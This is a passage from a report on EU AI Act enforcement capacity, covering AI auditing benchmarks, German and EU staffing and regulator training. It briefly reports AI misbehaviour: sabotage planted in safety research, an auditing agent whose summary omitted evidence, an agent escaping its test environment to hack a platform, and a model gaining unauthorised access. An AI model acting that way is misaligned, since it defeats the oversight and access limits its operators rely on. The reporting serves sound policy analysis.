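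Newer models are stronger. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026), three of them scored 32% to 37% at identifying planted problems, compared with 22% for people with AI assistance, although the margins of error don't rule out a tie. A person can still add a good deal. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test in which one expert working with an automated agent classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores pointed to only one of the three bad models. Its records contained the evidence for the other two, but its summary left that evidence out.

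False alarms are the other weakness. Liu and Yang's auditor reported problems in nearly every clean model. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those described irregularities that were real but tiny, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that the researchers couldn't find in the model. When a model had a planted flaw, the auditor nearly always listed it first, but on clean models the first item was often a false alarm. A simple script found all 24 flaws with no false reports, but the people who wrote it knew which kinds of flaw to look for and used the same measures as the check.

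AI tools may save auditors the most time in reading documents, because every audit involves a technical file. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 120 invented excerpts from files under the EU AI Act, including some for hiring and credit scoring. Legal experts rated how likely each excerpt was to comply, on a scale of one to five. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. The weakest was far too lenient, rating more than half of the excerpts above the median and almost none below it. An authority that used such a model to choose files for closer review would miss many that don't comply.

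The experts agreed only moderately. On one credit-scoring excerpt, two gave the highest rating and the third gave the lowest. A model that matches their median rating is therefore not necessarily right, and no court has yet said what the right answer is.

A model that audits long files may also invent findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them in batches of increasing size. The model invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers, instead of reporting that it hadn't processed everything. The researchers recommend small batches and an automatic check of every finding against the source text. Regulators need this check because a provider's lawyers could use a single invented quotation to cast doubt on the rest of a decision.

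Specialised AI assistants aren't reliably better than general ones. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five purpose-built assistants and three off-the-shelf systems on 110 questions about the AI Act. Only two of the five consistently did better than the off-the-shelf systems. A consultancy ran the test, and the questions covered the law as of May 2026, before the July amendments. An authority that wants to buy an assistant could run a similar test with its own questions and the current text of the Act.

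AI tools have done worst where an answer depends on judgement and no program can check it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed a clear preference. The best model in August 2026 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it may have done little better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77%. They picked a score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not decided which proposal counted as better, so the two scores in a pair could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

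The result applies only loosely to a regulator's work, because choosing between research proposals differs from deciding which complaint to pursue or whether a company's excuse is plausible. But the discussion stage is relevant to any authority that relies on expert opinion. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Among the scores they felt strongly about, agreement rose from 53% to 68%. Some of the disagreements arose only because one person had misread the proposal.

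Liu and Yang suggest that an AI auditor should propose problems and a program should check each one before a person reads it. That would save a small authority many hours of searching. The authority would still need an analyst to write the checking program and decide how large a disparity must be to count, and a lawyer to defend that choice at the hearing.

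## Staffing plans, headcounts and first enforcement under the EU AI Act

How many analysts and lawyers an authority needs depends on how many cases it takes on and how long each one lasts. Planners can estimate this with a simple formula:

posts = cases per year × hours per case ÷ hours per post

An authority that expects 40 audits a year at 400 hours each has 16,000 hours of work. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the authority needs ten posts. If a government has published its planned staff hours but no caseload, dividing those hours by a plausible audit length gives the number of audits the staff could complete.

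### Germany's staffing estimate

Germany's plan is detailed enough for this calculation. The figures come from the Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the bill to apply the AI Act that the federal government sent to parliament in March 2026. The bill makes the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy, the market surveillance authority for every AI system that no other authority covers. The agency supervises a private employer's hiring tool, but if a state government uses the same tool to recruit teachers, an authority of that state supervises it.

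The government estimated that the agency's market surveillance would take 1,708,800 minutes a year, which is 28,480 hours, or 17.8 full-time posts at 1,600 hours per post. That rate follows from other figures in the bill, such as the 768,000 minutes and eight posts for a federal office for security technology. The table converts the estimates for all the agency's tasks at the same rate.

| Task at the Federal Network Agency | Hours a year | Posts (rounded) |
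|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 28,480 | 17.8 |
| Receiving complaints and forwarding them to the right authority | 9,216 | 5.8 |
| Approving tests of high-risk systems under real conditions | 9,200 | 5.8 |
| Coordinating and advising other authorities | 6,400 | 4.0 |
| Supervising a "sandbox" where companies can try out AI systems | 5,328 | 3.3 |
| Supporting innovation | 3,072 | 1.9 |
| Acting as contact point for the EU and the public | 2,800 | 1.8 |
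| Fine proceedings | 2,656 | 1.7 |
| Approving and monitoring notified bodies | 1,600 | 1.0 |
| Total | 68,752 | 43.0 |

The surveillance staff would be well qualified. Senior-grade civil servants, who normally need a master's degree, would account for about 73% of their working time. Market surveillance would also get €4.1 million a year for running an IT system, training staff in AI and building networks, compared with €1.7 million for the staff themselves. The agency would spend 159,360 minutes a year on fine proceedings, less than a third of the time it would spend receiving and forwarding complaints.

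The bill assigns 33.2 of the 43 posts to specialist work and 9.8 to support, such as personnel, procurement and press work. The posts for the nine tasks also add up to 43, so the hours for each task seem to include a share of that support. If so, specialists would do only about 22,000 of the 28,480 hours of market surveillance.

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, gets about 19.6 posts' worth of time to check AI in banking and insurance, more than the Federal Network Agency has for its whole remit. The 16 states together get about 16.5 million minutes, or 172 posts. Little of this would help a rejected job applicant who complains about a private employer, because the states' surveillance mainly concerns AI in products that they already inspect, such as technical equipment. Senior-grade staff account for only 14% of the states' time. The estimate lists no staff time for the states' fine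 proceedings, although the surveillance figure may cover some of that work.

The German government described this estimate as subject to numerous uncertainties and expects that it may have to adjust capacity later. Nearly every row lists one case, meaning one authority for one year, so the estimate doesn't show how many audits are expected or how many hours each would take. Officials had no comparable earlier task to draw on, and they thought cases would differ so much that figures for a typical one would look more precise than they were. For the states, the government questioned authorities that account for 76.5% of state market surveillance and scaled up their answers. The 17.8 posts are closer to an informed guess than to a calculation from an expected caseload.

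The total may also be too low, because the estimate covers only work that results from choices in the German bill. It leaves out some tasks that follow directly from the EU Act, including several connected with high-risk systems.

The government expects AI specialists to be scarce and gave this as a reason not to divide supervision further, since several authorities would then compete for the same people. It also expects the Federal Network Agency to need outside experts at first, because its staff often have broad knowledge but don't specialise in particular areas of AI.

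Parliament's amendments changed the staffing only slightly. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the German parliament's budget committee, estimates that the agency would need two more posts, for a total of 45. With these posts, the agency would host a joint committee of federal and state officials, offer training and audit recommendations to other authorities, supervise AI at insurance brokers and investment intermediaries, and keep a register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. The two posts will probably not increase the number of audits.

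### How many systems the staff could audit

If an audit takes 400 hours, a little over three weeks for a team of three, 28,480 hours a year would allow 71 audits. If 5,000 high-risk systems fall within the agency's remit, that is 1.4% of them a year, and examining each system once would take about 70 years. The 400 hours and the 5,000 systems are assumptions, because no authority has completed such an audit and there will be no reliable count of systems until providers register them in the EU's database.

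The result depends heavily on both assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Hours per audit | Audits a year | Share of 1,000 systems | Share of 5,000 systems | Share of 20,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 284 | 28.4% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 400 | 71 | 7.1% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

An authority might be able to read the technical file and run one set of paired test applications in 100 hours. An audit could take more than 1,000 hours if the provider contests every request and the authority has to retest a corrected tool.

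All these figures are upper limits because they assume that staff only do audits. If support work takes its proportional share of the hours, the number of audits falls from 71 to about 55, or 1.1% of 5,000 systems. The same staff also have to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules. If those duties took half of the remaining time, the agency could complete about 27 audits a year.

If AI tools halved the time per audit, the upper limit would rise from 71 to 142 audits, still less than 3% of 5,000 systems. To audit a tenth of the systems every year at 400 hours each, the agency would need 125 posts for audits alone, about seven times the planned number. Moderate changes in staffing or technology would therefore not make it possible to audit every system routinely, so an authority of this size has to choose which systems to audit.

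### Why the published headcounts differ

Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has about 55 staff, compared with 45 posts in the German plan. If they divided their time in the same way as the German agency, they could complete about 91 audits of 400 hours each. This comparison is rough because AESIA has also spent time on guides and checklists for companies, and it is unclear from the headcount alone how many staff can analyse data.

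Published staff figures for the AI Office in Brussels range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different groups of staff. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the whole Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reported her answer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* a few months before the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

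*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the unit evaluating advanced models had 36 people. This is probably the same safety unit that Virkkunen put at over 40, and the New York Times at about 40 in September. Vacancies or differences in how temporary staff are counted might explain the small gap.

The AI Office's safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people in the summer of 2026, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. This is the most useful figure for enforcement because the rest of the Office's staff work in other units and the Office has other duties, such as encouraging the use of AI.

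Reports also differ on how many people the Office is adding. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) wrote on 31 July that the Office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring companies. Politis described about 40 contract posts becoming available during 2027. These are probably the same posts, since the Commission was still recruiting for about 40 in September. Nair, writing for the news site Forkast, gave 8 September as the deadline for applications from technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff, so the Office did not yet have 38 new investigators at work in August. If the Office fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 111.

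*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an earlier, larger plan in November 2025, to add 53 people for central enforcement and a regulatory sandbox. It isn't clear whether the 40 contract posts are among the 53.

The Office has still grown. In early 2025, the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act, and called for more than 200. By September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the supervisory staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site.

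That would be more than four times the 36 people in the safety unit, or slightly more than twice the 71 in both units. The posts for 2027 would cover nearly half of the increase from 71. Those posts are the Commission's only known commitment, and it has set no public target for 2030.

### Obstacles to hiring

Extra posts help only if the Office can fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Since Virkkunen's later figure was "more than 140", the Office probably missed its target, lost staff to other employers, or both.

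Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Rigid pay scales leave managers little room to improve an offer. Pay is similarly limited under the German bill, which values senior staff time at €67.60 an hour, or about €108,000 a year.

The pay gap matters most in recruiting people who can evaluate the largest AI models. An audit of a hiring tool needs a statistician, a data engineer and a lawyer, and few of them will have offers from a leading AI company. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. Pay may therefore be less of a problem for a national authority recruiting auditors for hiring or credit systems than it is for the AI Office.

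Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The post of lead scientific adviser took much longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and the European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, in July 2026, about 19 months later.

Nationality rules further shrink the pool of candidates. Staff must be EU citizens, and people who know the process describe informal pressure to balance hires across the 27 member states. Many European specialists have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

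The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has avoided several of these problems. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, roughly 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Its founders also kept it outside much of the normal government bureaucracy. The institute started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

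The comparison is useful for recruitment but less so for enforcement. The institute has no equivalent of the AI Act to apply, so its staff can concentrate on testing and research. They don't have to give companies a chance to respond, write decisions that will survive an appeal or collect fines. If the AI Office adopted the institute's pay and nationality rules, it would probably fill technical posts faster, but it would still need lawyers and case handlers.

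### Late designations

Some national authorities can't recruit for this work because their governments haven't formally assigned it to them. By the June 2026 count given earlier, only nine of the 27 member states had fully met the August 2025 deadline, and six had named no authority.

Germany's federal government sent its bill to parliament seven months after the deadline, and the budget committee reported on it only in June 2026. The government had considered creating one central authority for all AI systems, possibly through a treaty with the states, but rejected the idea mainly because the process would take too long to meet the legal deadline.

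For an applicant, the lack of a designated authority matters more than a shortage of staff. An understaffed authority can still register a complaint and return to it later. Without a designated authority, nobody has a clear legal basis to demand the provider's data under the Act, and authorities in other countries have no counterpart to ask for help. In August 2026, the European Commission acknowledged that effective enforcement depends on member states properly designating their authorities and giving them adequate resources.

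Member states still have time to prepare for audits of high-risk systems, because the duties for those systems start only in December 2027. They have less excuse for delays with the bans and transparency rules, which national authorities should have been enforcing since August 2026. A government that names its authority in early 2027 and then needs several months to fill each post will have little time for training, so its staff will be inexperienced when the first complaints about hiring tools arrive.

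### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers began on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, and describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

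Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the companies' perspective in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Until August, he found the Office's approach very cooperative. The requests then showed that it expected providers to have their documentation ready, to have checked whether their models posed "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm), and to have either signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

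In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had also sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office sent the requests after judging that the documents the companies had provided voluntarily were insufficient.

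Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times called the Hugging Face case a murky area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. More staff would help the Office investigate what happened, but only a court can settle whether the Act applies.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

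As of early December 2026, the AI Office had announced no fines or orders to withdraw a model, and there were no reports that it had opened formal proceedings or compelled access to a model for testing. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk covered on 24 November, urged the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of the "escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories evidently believed that enforcement hadn't yet gone beyond requests.

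Four months is a short time for a complex investigation, so the lack of fines is weak evidence that the Office is too small. An office with 500 staff might also have started by requesting information. The speed of the first requests suggests that the Office had prepared them before August. It would be more worrying if the Office still hadn't analysed the companies' answers by mid-2027, since checking 30 replies takes far more work than sending the requests.

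The record contains almost nothing about national authorities. Member states discussed their experience with market surveillance and banned practices at a European AI Board meeting in November 2026, but Uuk's account of the Commission's summary mentions no decision against a company. All known enforcement steps concern large general-purpose models, so they offer little evidence of how an authority would handle a hiring tool.

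### Whether a small, selective enforcer is enough

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. The Office does not plan to investigate every provider in depth, and a small staff can achieve a good deal if most companies correct problems after these discussions.

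The small number of companies makes this plausible for general-purpose models. The Office has 71 people in its two enforcement units and a little over 30 companies on the first list, or about two people per company. That is enough staff to follow each company's products, and they would probably notice if a company ignored them. The ratio will worsen as the Office takes on AI systems too, but it will still be far better than at a national authority. The German agency, for example, would have one surveillance post for every 281 systems if 5,000 were in scope.

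The coverage rate of 1.4% may make the German position look worse than it is. One hiring tool can serve thousands of employers, so a single correction by the provider can protect many applicants. An authority that picks widely used tools will therefore achieve much more than one that picks systems at random. If 40 providers supplied most of the hiring tools in Germany, the agency could in principle audit all of them in one year and have 31 audits left for everything else. It could also rely on work done abroad, because authorities report serious findings to the Commission and to each other. The German bill sets aside five posts for an institute that passes on such reports.

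A selective approach depends on the authority learning which cases to select, and this is its weakness. AI Founders expects enforcement to depend on complaints for now, and advises Czech companies that their main risk is a complaint, not a random audit. The article bases this on the 36 people in Brussels, although a national authority would supervise most of those companies' systems. Complaints work well when people can see the harm, but a rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't compare it with 300 other applicants' scores. A tool that slightly lowers the ranking of every older applicant could therefore harm thousands of people without anyone complaining.

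Information from companies has a similar weakness. November's open letter pointed out that the most demanding duties for advanced models rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. The Office found the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, which supports this concern, but that case had already made headlines. With a less visible problem, the Office might have had no reason to ask for more. Voss, who had called for more than 200 staff, complained in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

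A small authority could compensate by choosing some cases at random. The precision of a random sample depends mostly on the number of systems audited and very little on the size of the market. If an authority audited 20 randomly chosen systems and found no serious breach, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all systems had one. With 71 audits, the limit would fall to about 4%. These figures assume that audits find every serious breach, and the tests with planted faults give good reason to doubt that. Even so, a rough estimate would help the authority see whether complaints were missing a large problem.

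Measuring noncompliance takes far fewer staff than correcting it. If 10% of 5,000 systems broke the rules, 71 random audits would find about seven of the 500 noncompliant systems. Targeted audits would find more, but most of the remaining systems would change only if their providers thought an audit and a penalty were likely enough to justify the cost of compliance. The German plan leaves little capacity for penalties. If a contested fine took 500 hours, the agency's 2,656 hours for fine proceedings would cover five cases a year.

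## What regulators say they lack, and how they are trained

A headcount doesn't show whether the people in those posts can do the work. Regulators have described in interviews what they lack, and several public bodies have set up courses for them. The organisers have published attendance and satisfaction figures, but no evidence on whether participants audit better afterwards.

### Interviews with data protection authorities

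The most detailed interviews come from data protection, where authorities have enforced the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 70 interviews across all 27 member states. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) reports that at most authorities the interviewers spoke separately to the head, an official in charge of international cooperation, and another in charge of complaints, investigations or sanctions. The interviews covered independence, capacity, new technology, investigative powers, penalties and cooperation with other regulators.

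An "overwhelming majority" of interviewees said that workloads had grown significantly under the GDPR, and a large majority called the lack of money and staff a major obstacle to meeting all their legal duties. Authorities must deal with every complaint, even petty and repetitive ones, so short-staffed authorities cut the work they can postpone. Some interviewees said their authority couldn't open investigations on its own initiative at all. The same pattern would harm AI supervision, because complaints alone would miss many faults.

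Several interviewees had trouble competing with the private sector for lawyers and IT specialists. In some countries, authorities hire through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. The authorities then have to train them on the job, and interviewees said this slowed the work and lowered its quality. They also reported difficulty assessing electronic evidence. Some wanted the power to investigate under a concealed identity, which EU law already gives to market surveillance authorities.

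In most interviews, staff said they were still adapting to their wider mandate four or five years after the GDPR took effect. AI authorities that start recruiting in 2027 may need about as long to adapt.

### Studies of AI supervisors

The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 study commissioned by the UK government's Office for AI, drew on interviews with staff at a wider range of regulators, varying in size and sector, about their readiness to regulate AI and to use it themselves. It found gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, in individual organisations and among the people involved. Interviewees reported difficulty attracting and keeping talent, and saw a need for a shared vocabulary and joint training.

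The institute recommended a common hub for all regulators, hosted by an independent centre of excellence in AI. The institute itself fits that description, so this recommendation deserves more caution than the interview findings. Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* (2024) reported that the government later chose to put £10m into regulators' AI skills. The report came in February 2024, when ministers confirmed that existing regulators would supervise AI in their own fields.

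Newer work on supervisors under the AI Act relies on expert discussion and legal analysis, not on interviews like the 70 FRA conducted. In May 2025, UNESCO brought together supervisors, policymakers and researchers, who largely agreed on the main challenges, according to its *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025). These included building capable institutions, cooperating with other regulators and turning principles into daily practice. The legal analysis *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the shortage of specialists is particularly acute for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and that the EU and its member states are making the shortage worse by recruiting at the same time.

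*MARLA* (2026), a conceptual paper on assessments under the AI Act, describes a different problem: technical teams design tests from their understanding of the system, legal teams review requirements from their reading of the text, and communication is worst where the two have to work together. The paper is mainly about companies that must comply, but an authority that puts its lawyers and engineers in separate units could easily have the same problem, which hiring more of both wouldn't fix.

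### The limits of self-report

Regulators have a reason to report a shortage, because doing so supports their requests for money. FRA's interviewees included heads of authorities, who usually negotiate the budget, and FRA was collecting the material for the European Commission's evaluation of the GDPR. Interviewing three people separately can expose disagreements within an authority, but all three benefit if the authority gets more funds. FRA had reported similar shortages in 2010 and 2014, which either a lasting shortage or a lasting incentive to report one could explain.

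The admission that on-the-job training harmed the quality of work is somewhat more credible because it reflects badly on the authority, although it also helps the case for higher pay. FRA mostly describes its results with words such as "several" and "most", so readers can't tell from the interviews how common each problem is or which authorities are worst off. FRA also did not set out to compare budgets or numbers of investigations.

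Interviews also don't reveal gaps that staff don't know they have. For example, an official who doesn't know that graduation year can be a proxy for age won't say they need training on it.

FRA recommends independent reviews of authorities' workloads, which would reduce the first problem. The last problem requires giving staff a task and checking what they miss.

### Existing courses

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned two training courses at the request of the Greek authority. One of them, *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection* (Almada, 2025), provides about 15 hours of self-study in 14 units of three sessions each. It assumes knowledge of the GDPR but no technical background, and is meant to give privacy professionals the vocabulary to talk to software developers. The course follows an AI system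 from the first idea to the end of its use, then covers topics such as fairness, transparency and large language models. One session is on requirements for AI audits.

Each unit ends with multiple-choice questions, an explanation of why the wrong answers are wrong, and a discussion topic. Almada suggests that an instructor could spend 30 minutes or an hour on each session, for a total of 21 to 42 hours of teaching.

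The technical course is for cybersecurity professionals, developers and organisations that use AI. The EDPB's *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data* sets out five modules covering basic terms, data flows, secure development, deployment and monitoring, and audit checklists with practical cases.

Both courses would suit a new authority as an introduction. But they are mainly for people inside organisations that build or use AI, so an authority would have to add its own material on compelling organisations to hand over documents, questioning reluctant engineers and defending decisions on appeal.

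The EDPB has also tried to keep both courses current by publishing them online in versions that outside experts can help revise. The legal text, *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection* (Almada, 2026), last changed on 30 January 2026, and the technical text, *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data* (Glerean, 2026), on 6 May 2026. Both versions predate the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, so anyone using them needs a supplement on the new start dates and the AI Office's wider role.

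The EDPB held a two-day in-person "bootcamp" on AI and AI auditing in Brussels in October 2025. According to its *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2025* (2026), about 50 experts from 24 authorities attended, and at least 16 had also been to the first of the three bootcamps held so far. The format seems to work as a refresher for a core group, but roughly two people from each authority can't bring a whole team up to standard unless they teach their colleagues afterwards.

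The largest of these programmes, run jointly by UNESCO, the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) and the European Commission, lasted from December 2023 to December 2025. The European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities* reports that more than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states took part in person, and that eight specialised modules drew more than 200 registrations. The project also produced three case studies (one on an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits), a map of the steps to compliance, a toolkit for trainers and a board game called *Red Flag Rising*. RDI's *UNESCO publicaties* (2025) links to most of the written material, so authorities that missed the sessions can still use it.

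The project's first workbook, *Enhancing Governance Use Cases For Supervisory Authorities* (Fernandez, 2024), gives officials practice on ten invented cases, with names such as AI Credit, RemoteExam and Zen Employ. Officials read a case, answer questions common to all ten and others specific to that case, and then discuss the wider lessons. Each case ends with a list of legal provisions that officials can check their answers against. The exercises are good practice in spotting legal issues, but learning to measure a disparity would also require data or a working system to query.

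### Training "as needed" in Germany

In Germany, by contrast, opposition members of parliament asked in early 2026 what qualifications the Federal Network Agency's staff had for supervising compliance with the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They also asked how often the staff received training, on what subjects and from whom.

In its reply in the Bundestag's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026), the government listed the professional backgrounds of the platform-law staff, including law, economics, IT and social science. It said they can take external and internal training "as needed" (*bei Bedarf*), but gave no interval, subject or provider. The government said it could not yet describe the staff for the AI Act because parliament had not passed the law that would give the agency its tasks.

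That is a fair reason for having no details about AI staff in February 2026, and the following month's bill did budget for staff training. But the platform-law staff were already at work. Training "as needed" depends on staff or their managers noticing a gap. It is likely to work well for a lawyer who has to learn a new procedure, but badly for one who doesn't realise that a bias report lacks a margin of error.

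### Designing a programme for a new authority

Staff at a new authority need different training for different jobs because they start with different gaps. Lawyers need enough statistics to recognise when a sample is too small to support a finding. Inspectors need practice in interviewing engineers and preserving digital evidence. Data scientists often know the statistics already, but may never have had to save a test so that a hostile expert can repeat it a year later. Managers need their own track because they choose cases, estimate their cost and decide when to pay for outside help, and a poor choice can waste more hours than an analyst's poor test.

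Separate tracks alone would reinforce the divide that *MARLA* describes. Having mixed teams work through a complete case file would remedy this. For the hiring tool, trainers could build a small ranking program and a technical file with several planted faults. The program might score applicants by graduation year, the file might leave out one set of test results, and the logs might omit the model version.

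The team would receive only the applicant's complaint. A lawyer and an analyst would draft the first request for documents together, and a trainer playing the provider would hand over only what they asked for, so they wouldn't get the test results if they forgot to request them. The team would then run paired applications through the program, interview someone playing the developer, and write a decision. A second team would act for the provider, trying to repeat the tests and looking for gaps in the reasoning. After the hearing, the trainers would reveal the planted faults.

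Inspectors on secondment can learn things an exercise can't teach them, such as how a regulator handles a long dispute. The EDPB runs a secondment programme for data protection authorities, though its 2026 report gives no results. An inspector might learn more about the software by spending a few months at a company that sells hiring tools, but that would create a conflict of interest, so another regulator or a university is a safer host.

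Regulators should hold refresher training on a regular schedule and also after events such as a change in the law, the appearance of an unfamiliar type of system, or a lost appeal. Zandermann, of the Tony Blair Institute, proposes in the UNESCO report that authorities keep an "evidence library" of precedents, failures and corrective actions. He considers a structured case library a suitable first step for a new supervisor, and reserves real-time monitoring of AI systems for advanced ones. That order makes sense for a small team, because the library costs little and each closed case can become an exercise for the next recruits.

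The table sketches a hypothetical first year of training for a team of three lawyers, three inspectors, three data specialists and a manager. The self-study in the first row uses the EDPB's figure of 15 hours, plus five for the 2026 amendments. The event in the sixth row is as long as the EDPB's bootcamp. The other hours are assumptions.

| Months | Activity | Who takes part | Hours each | Total hours |
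|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-study on AI and the law, with an update on the 2026 amendments | All ten | 20 | 200 |
| 2–3 | Separate tracks for lawyers, inspectors, data specialists and the manager | All ten | 30 | 300 |
| 4–6 | Three short written cases in mixed teams | All ten | 24 | 240 |
| 7–9 | Full mock audit of a hiring tool, with a hearing | All ten | 40 | 400 |
| 7–10 | Four-week secondment to another regulator | Two | 160 | 320 |
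| 11 | Two-day event with other authorities | Three | 16 | 48 |
| 12 | New mock file, feedback and refresher | All ten | 16 | 160 |
| Total | | | | 1,668 |

At 1,600 working hours a year per person, this takes about 10% of the team's time, or roughly one full-time post. If an audit takes 400 hours, the authority will complete about four fewer audits in its first year. These figures exclude trainers' time and the work of building the mock system, but several countries could share both, since they can reuse the same planted faults once someone has translated the file. If a government leaves training time out of its staffing plan, its staff will either complete fewer audits than it expected or skip the training.

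### Shared experts

Even a well-trained team of ten will lack some specialists. The largest pool of outside experts with a published record is the EDPB's, set up in 2022 to help data protection authorities with investigations and enforcement. By November 2025, it listed 635 experts, of whom 453 had confirmed legal expertise, 160 technical expertise and only 21 both. The small number with both suggests that it would be hard for every authority to hire someone who can do both the legal and the technical work, which is another reason to train mixed teams.

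Authorities may not use the list of experts much, despite its length. The EDPB aims for about ten projects a year and had launched 30 by the end of 2025, but only nine authorities had proposed any. If each project used one expert, more than 95% of the people on the list would never have worked on a project.

The projects also take months. A guide to privacy risks in large language models took about seven, and a study of Belgian data brokers took about ten. The pool is therefore better suited to building shared methods than to helping with an investigation due next month. One of its most practical products is a free program for auditing websites, which now lets colleagues share their work through a secure server. A similar program that submitted paired job applications and recorded the scores would save every AI authority from writing its own.

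Besides the EU's scientific panel, AI authorities can draw on the European AI Board. Marcelin notes that the Board's tasks include collecting technical and regulatory expertise and sharing it among member states. Germany also plans a coordination and competence centre at the Federal Network Agency to support other authorities. The four posts planned for coordination and advice must serve federal bodies and 16 states, so most of those authorities will still need someone who can recognise a technical problem before asking for help.

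Informal networks may be quicker. The UNESCO project helped create the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, and participants in the 2025 roundtable said older groups, including a European working group of AI authorities, had sped up preparation. An official who has met a counterpart abroad can quickly ask whether the same hiring tool has caused trouble there, though confidentiality rules limit how much the counterpart can answer.

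### Sandboxes as training

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, before the system goes on sale. The UK's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016, and the AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. Unlike courses, a sandbox lets an authority's staff work on a real system with the engineers who are still building it. Spain's guides for companies grew out of a sandbox pilot, and they shared what officials had learned with people who hadn't taken part.

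Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that sandboxes may improve regulators' ability to supervise and assess new technology, but finds a "dearth of empirical research" on their effects. Studies of financial sandboxes have linked them to higher investment in start-ups and found mixed results on competition, but neither outcome measures what the officials learned.

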